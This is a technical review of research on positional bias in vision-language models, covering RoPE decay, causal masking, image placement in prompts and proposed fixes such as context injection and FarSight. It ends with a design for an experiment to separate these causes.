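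Their resolution test, in which the pattern hardly changed, is weaker evidence than it seems because they ran it only on Qwen2.5-VL, which indexes height and width separately. In that model, an 840 by 840 pixel composite takes up 30 by 30 tokens, so no patch is more than about 30 steps from the question on any axis. In a model that numbers tokens in raster order, the same image would span 900 steps, and doubling its width and height would quadruple that.

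One example does fit the distance explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues pasted a picture at different places on a large black background and asked Fuyu-8B whether there was an object. The probability of the correct answer, "yes", was highest when the picture was at the bottom. Fuyu has no separate vision encoder, so it may depend more on token order than LLaVA does. Distance could therefore matter in some models, but it can't be the general explanation.

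### Whether RoPE weakens distant tokens at all

Su and colleagues showed that an upper limit on the attention score falls with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, argue that the score itself falls only under special conditions. It falls when the query and key already point the same way, because rotation then pulls them apart. If they start out misaligned, rotation can bring them together and raise the score. For queries and keys with independent, normally distributed entries, the expected score is zero at every distance. Barbero and colleagues also prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that receives the most attention at exactly that distance.

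In Gemma 7B, a text model, the queries and keys are longest in the slowest-turning pairs, which suggests that those pairs influence attention most. The fast pairs matter mainly in a few attention heads that attend to fixed positions, such as the previous token. If vision-language models work the same way, the length of an image's token sequence should make little difference to most heads. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the slowest pair turns by only about four degrees across the whole image.

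This evidence comes from text, and the length of a pair sets only an upper limit on its contribution. Li and Zhang, also using text, found that the average score did fall with distance for real queries and keys from Vicuna. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* notes that earlier studies disagree about what the fast and slow pairs do. Decay seems to depend on the trained model, so measuring it on image tokens would be better than assuming it.

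The layer where attention weakens also matters. Xing and colleagues measured attention in the language model's first layer and found it weaker for distant patches. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* tested which attention heads pass on information about an object. The researchers ran a model on a photograph and on a copy with the object removed, then transferred the output of one head at a time from the first run to the second. In LLaVA, the heads that helped restore the right answer were mostly in layers 11 to 16, and nearly all other heads had almost no effect. The weaker attention in the first layer may therefore have little influence on whether the model recognizes an object.

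### Images placed after the question

In *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Gan, Song and colleagues found that moving the whole image closer to the answer generally lowered accuracy, though it should help if distance is the problem. When the image came after the question instead of before it, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.4 to 45.8 percent on MMStar and from 82.8 to 65.2 percent on AI2D. Idefics2, another open model, fell from 75.1 to 29.5 percent on MMBench. The exception was MuirBench, which tests reasoning over several images. There the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost the same either way, and the 3-billion-parameter version gained 3.5 points with the image after the question.

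Gan and colleagues also report a U-shaped curve, with the lowest accuracy when the image is in the middle of the text. The curve appears in their plots but not in their tables, where the scores for an image in the middle are identical to those for an image at the end, on all seven benchmarks and for both model sizes. One set of scores was probably copied by mistake.

In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) tested seven models on six datasets. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing any text first.

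| Place of the image | Tokens between image and answer | Accuracy, all models | Four Qwen models | Three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 45–51 | 70.8% | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| Between instruction and question | 43–46 | 70.9% | 74.7% | 65.7% |
| Between question and options | 31–33 | 67.4% | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| After the options | 4–6 | 52.2% | 64.8% | 35.3% |

Accuracy is lowest when the image comes last in the prompt, closest to the answer. But putting the image last also prevents the question's tokens from attending to it and makes the prompt unlike most of those the model saw in training.

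How the models were trained probably explains much of the loss. The standard prompt format for the two LLaVA models in the study always puts the image first, so Zhang had to insert the image tokens by hand to put them anywhere else. When the three non-Qwen models chose a pet's breed from 26 options, their average accuracy fell from 57.4 to 4.3 percent, about the level of random guessing. That drop looks more like a failure to handle an unfamiliar prompt than a change in how well the models process the image.

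Gan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on extra examples that mix images and text. When the image came last, accuracy rose on four benchmarks and fell on four. This result doesn't rule out training as the cause, because a short round of fine-tuning may be too little to undo the effects of pre-training.

Zhang's conclusions about distance are inconsistent. In one passage, Zhang calls distance a possible explanation that the study can't separate from the others, but in the summary of controls, Zhang lists it among the explanations they exclude. The second claim is based on the finding that 14 to 72 percent of answers still changed between placements at the same distance. This shows that something other than distance matters, but distance could still have an effect.

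### What the causal mask favours

The mask limits the context of early tokens, but it also gives them more influence. Suppose there are three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from all three. In the second layer, it again takes a third from each. But the first token contains only its own content, and half of the second token's content comes from the first. The third token therefore gets 11/18 of its content from the first token, 5/18 from the second and 2/18 from itself.

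*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for simplified networks made only of attention layers. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100 percent. If a block of tokens at the start can attend to one another, the influence spreads over the whole block. RoPE can counteract the mask by giving more weight to nearby tokens within each layer, so the overall effect depends on the number of layers.

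Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the mask and RoPE had similarly opposed effects in text. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared ordinary runs with runs in which the documents kept their RoPE positions but could not attend to one another. In general, the mask favoured documents far from the end of the prompt, and RoPE favoured those near the end.

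The mask could therefore lower accuracy at the top of an image, because patches there lack context, or raise it, because those patches influence everything after them. The LLaVA models' high accuracy in the top row fits the second possibility. But because the mask could explain either result, this explanation is hard to refute without changing the mask.

### Adaptive Global Context Injection

Zhu and colleagues favour the explanation that early patches lack context. They first tried to rule out the vision encoder as the cause by pasting 1,000 pictures at nine places on a white background. The similarity between the encoder's projected output and the caption's word vectors hardly changed with location. The encoder may still contribute, because this measure is coarse and Fan and colleagues found position patterns when they trained a classifier on an encoder's output.

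Their remedy, Adaptive Global Context Injection, adds a share of the average image token to every image token. If v₁ to v_L are the L image tokens that enter the language model, then

g = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_L) / L

v′ᵢ = vᵢ + λ(1 − cos(vᵢ, g)) g

The cosine is 1 when a token points in the same direction as the average token and lower otherwise, so unusual tokens receive more of the average. With λ = 0.5, a token with a cosine of 0.9 receives 5 percent of the average token, and one with a cosine of 0.2 receives 40 percent. The token order, indices and attention mask do not change. A patch in the top row still can't attend to later patches, but its token now contains a summary of them.

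The table shows the results on the nine-cell probe. The last column estimates the variance that would remain if the model had only become more likely to answer yes, using the same bell-curve method as for the shared index.

| Model | Average accuracy before | After | Variance before | After | Expected from more yes answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 70.82 | 80.75 | 14.93 | 8.05 | about 9.3 |
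| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.47 | 78.44 | 5.98 | 3.45 | about 4.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 83.98 | 85.50 | 2.82 | 2.56 | about 2.5 |
| Gemma3n-E4B | 89.32 | 97.13 | 2.39 | 0.25 | about 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.49 | 89.56 | 1.54 | 0.84 | about 0.8 |

(Zhu and colleagues print an average of 87.44 for Qwen3-VL after injection, but its nine cells average 78.44, so two digits were probably swapped.)

Accuracy becomes more even in all five models while the indices stay the same. But the correct answer on this probe is always yes, and a greater tendency to answer yes would account for about 80 percent of the fall in variance for LLaVA-v1.6, nearly all of it for Gemma3n, and a little over half for Qwen3-VL.

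POPE includes questions about absent objects, so its results partly test whether the method makes models readier to say yes. The rate at which a model wrongly says yes can be calculated from its accuracy and F1. On the adversarial version, this rate rises from about 8.8 to 10.0 percent for LLaVA-v1.6 and slightly for Gemma3n and InternVL3, but falls from about 21 to 17 percent for Qwen3-VL. The Qwen3-VL result is therefore the best evidence that the method itself makes accuracy more even, although a model's readiness to say yes could differ between the two tests.

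The gains also don't fit the explanation behind the method. If early patches suffer from a lack of context, the top row should start out weakest and gain most. In LLaVA-v1.6, the top row was already the strongest, and it gained 8.6 points, compared with 11.2 in the bottom row. In Qwen3-VL, the top row gained 5.4 points and the bottom row 6.5. A larger λ supplies more context, but in LLaVA-v1.6 the variance peaked at intermediate values of λ instead of falling steadily as λ rose.

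Fine-tuning may explain some of the improvement because, as with the shared index, Zhu and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with baselines that had no fine-tuning. The extra training could also account for the method's 7-point gain on four-option MMMU-Pro with Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.2 points for InternVL3.

They also trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with injection, and it averages 86.98 on POPE. That is 5.6 points above the sampled baseline they list (81.38), but Chen and colleagues' retrained raster model averages 87.03, so there is no sign of a gain over a properly trained baseline.

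### Adjusting attention directly

A different group, Zhu, Tao, Dong and Xu, also doubts that distance is a general cause. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Attention Calibration* (2025), they found that the favoured region differs between models. According to Zhu and colleagues, who built the nine-cell probe, the paper argues that the decay explanation does not generalize across architectures and proposes two ways to rebalance attention across the image.

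Such differences suggest that training contributes to the unevenness. LLaVA-v1.6 and LLaVA-NeXT arrange and mask their image tokens the same way, but the central cell is among the worst in one and better than average in the other. Distance and masking alone can't explain this contrast, since they are the same in both. The two models use different language models, so something those language models learned must contribute.

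In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce FarSight, which changes how the mask works while the model generates its answer. Normally, a token's attention weights add up to one, even if none of the tokens it can attend to is useful. FarSight gives the blocked later positions scores of −σ, −2σ and so on, includes them when calculating the weights, and then sets their weights to zero, so the remaining weights add up to less than one. For example, if a token can attend to three tokens with scores of 0, two later positions are blocked, and σ is 1, then each of the three tokens gets 28.5 percent of the attention instead of 33.3. FarSight discards the other 14 percent.

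Tang and colleagues motivate FarSight partly by long-term decay. But the method does not change the token indices or give early patches access to content from later tokens, so those patches still lack context. If FarSight reduces hallucination, that would suggest that surplus attention on unhelpful tokens is harmful, which is a different problem from distance or missing context.

### Naming objects and locating them

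The cause may also depend on the task. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* reports that feeding image tokens to the language model in random order lowered the box score from 35.3 to 1.9 percent in LLaVA-7B and from 72.6 to 4.7 percent in InternVL3.5-8B. This score averages the share of correct boxes at three overlap thresholds. The share of objects named correctly rose from 58.1 to 62.4 percent in LLaVA-7B and fell only from 83.3 to 81.2 percent in InternVL3.5-8B.

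Naming an object therefore seems to depend little on where its tokens are in the sequence, although a random shuffle could hide opposite effects in different parts of the image. Drawing a box, however, depends heavily on where the tokens are. In the tokens that the language model receives, simple classifiers can reliably identify little more than the four corners. They identify position better over the following layers, which suggests that the language model works out much of the layout itself. Their accuracy peaks earlier in InternVL3.5-8B (layer 7) than in LLaVA-7B, and it remains highest at the corners.

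Boxes could therefore be less accurate away from the corners because the model is less certain where those patches are, even if it attends to them equally well. This is a guess, since the study doesn't break down box accuracy by region, but it fits part of the *CIVET* result, in which models identified an object's position best when it was in a corner or the centre.

### An experiment to separate the causes

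A clean test would vary the indices, the mask and the training images independently. LLaVA-1.5 would be practical because several groups have already retrained it. Each model would have either raster indices or one shared index, and either the causal mask or a mask that lets all image tokens attend to one another. Its training images would be either ordinary photographs or the same photographs placed at random positions on a larger blank canvas, so that subjects appeared in all parts of the image. The researchers would have to correct any coordinates and location words in the training text to match the new positions. Training each of the eight combinations three times would take 24 runs.

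The test images could resemble those of Xing and colleagues, with a single object pasted onto a plain background. At each location, the model would answer one question about the object and one about an object that isn't there. Because the image contains only one object, a false yes can also be assigned to a location. A standard measure of how well a model tells the two cases apart is

d′ = z(share of correct yes answers) − z(share of false yes answers)

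where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose the model correctly says yes 80 percent of the time in one corner and wrongly says yes 20 percent of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.68. In another corner the figures are 60 and 5 percent, which gives 1.90. The second corner looks 20 points worse on a test where every answer is yes, but the model actually distinguishes objects better there.

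With 1,000 objects and a 6 by 6 grid, each model would answer 72,000 questions, and the standard error of each percentage would be at most 1.6 points. If distance causes the gap, d′ should be even across the grid in all the models with a shared index, whatever their mask and training images. If the mask or the training images cause it, changing that factor should remove the gap instead. A gap in all eight kinds of model would suggest that the cause is the vision encoder, which they would share.

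Researchers could use the existing pasted-object answers to test whether the models have learned where objects usually appear in photographs. Distance and masking should affect a lamp and a shoe in the same way, while this learning should make lamps easier to recognize near the top of the image and shoes near the bottom. The COCO labels give each object's position in its original photograph, so researchers could check whether the models were more accurate on objects pasted close to their original positions.
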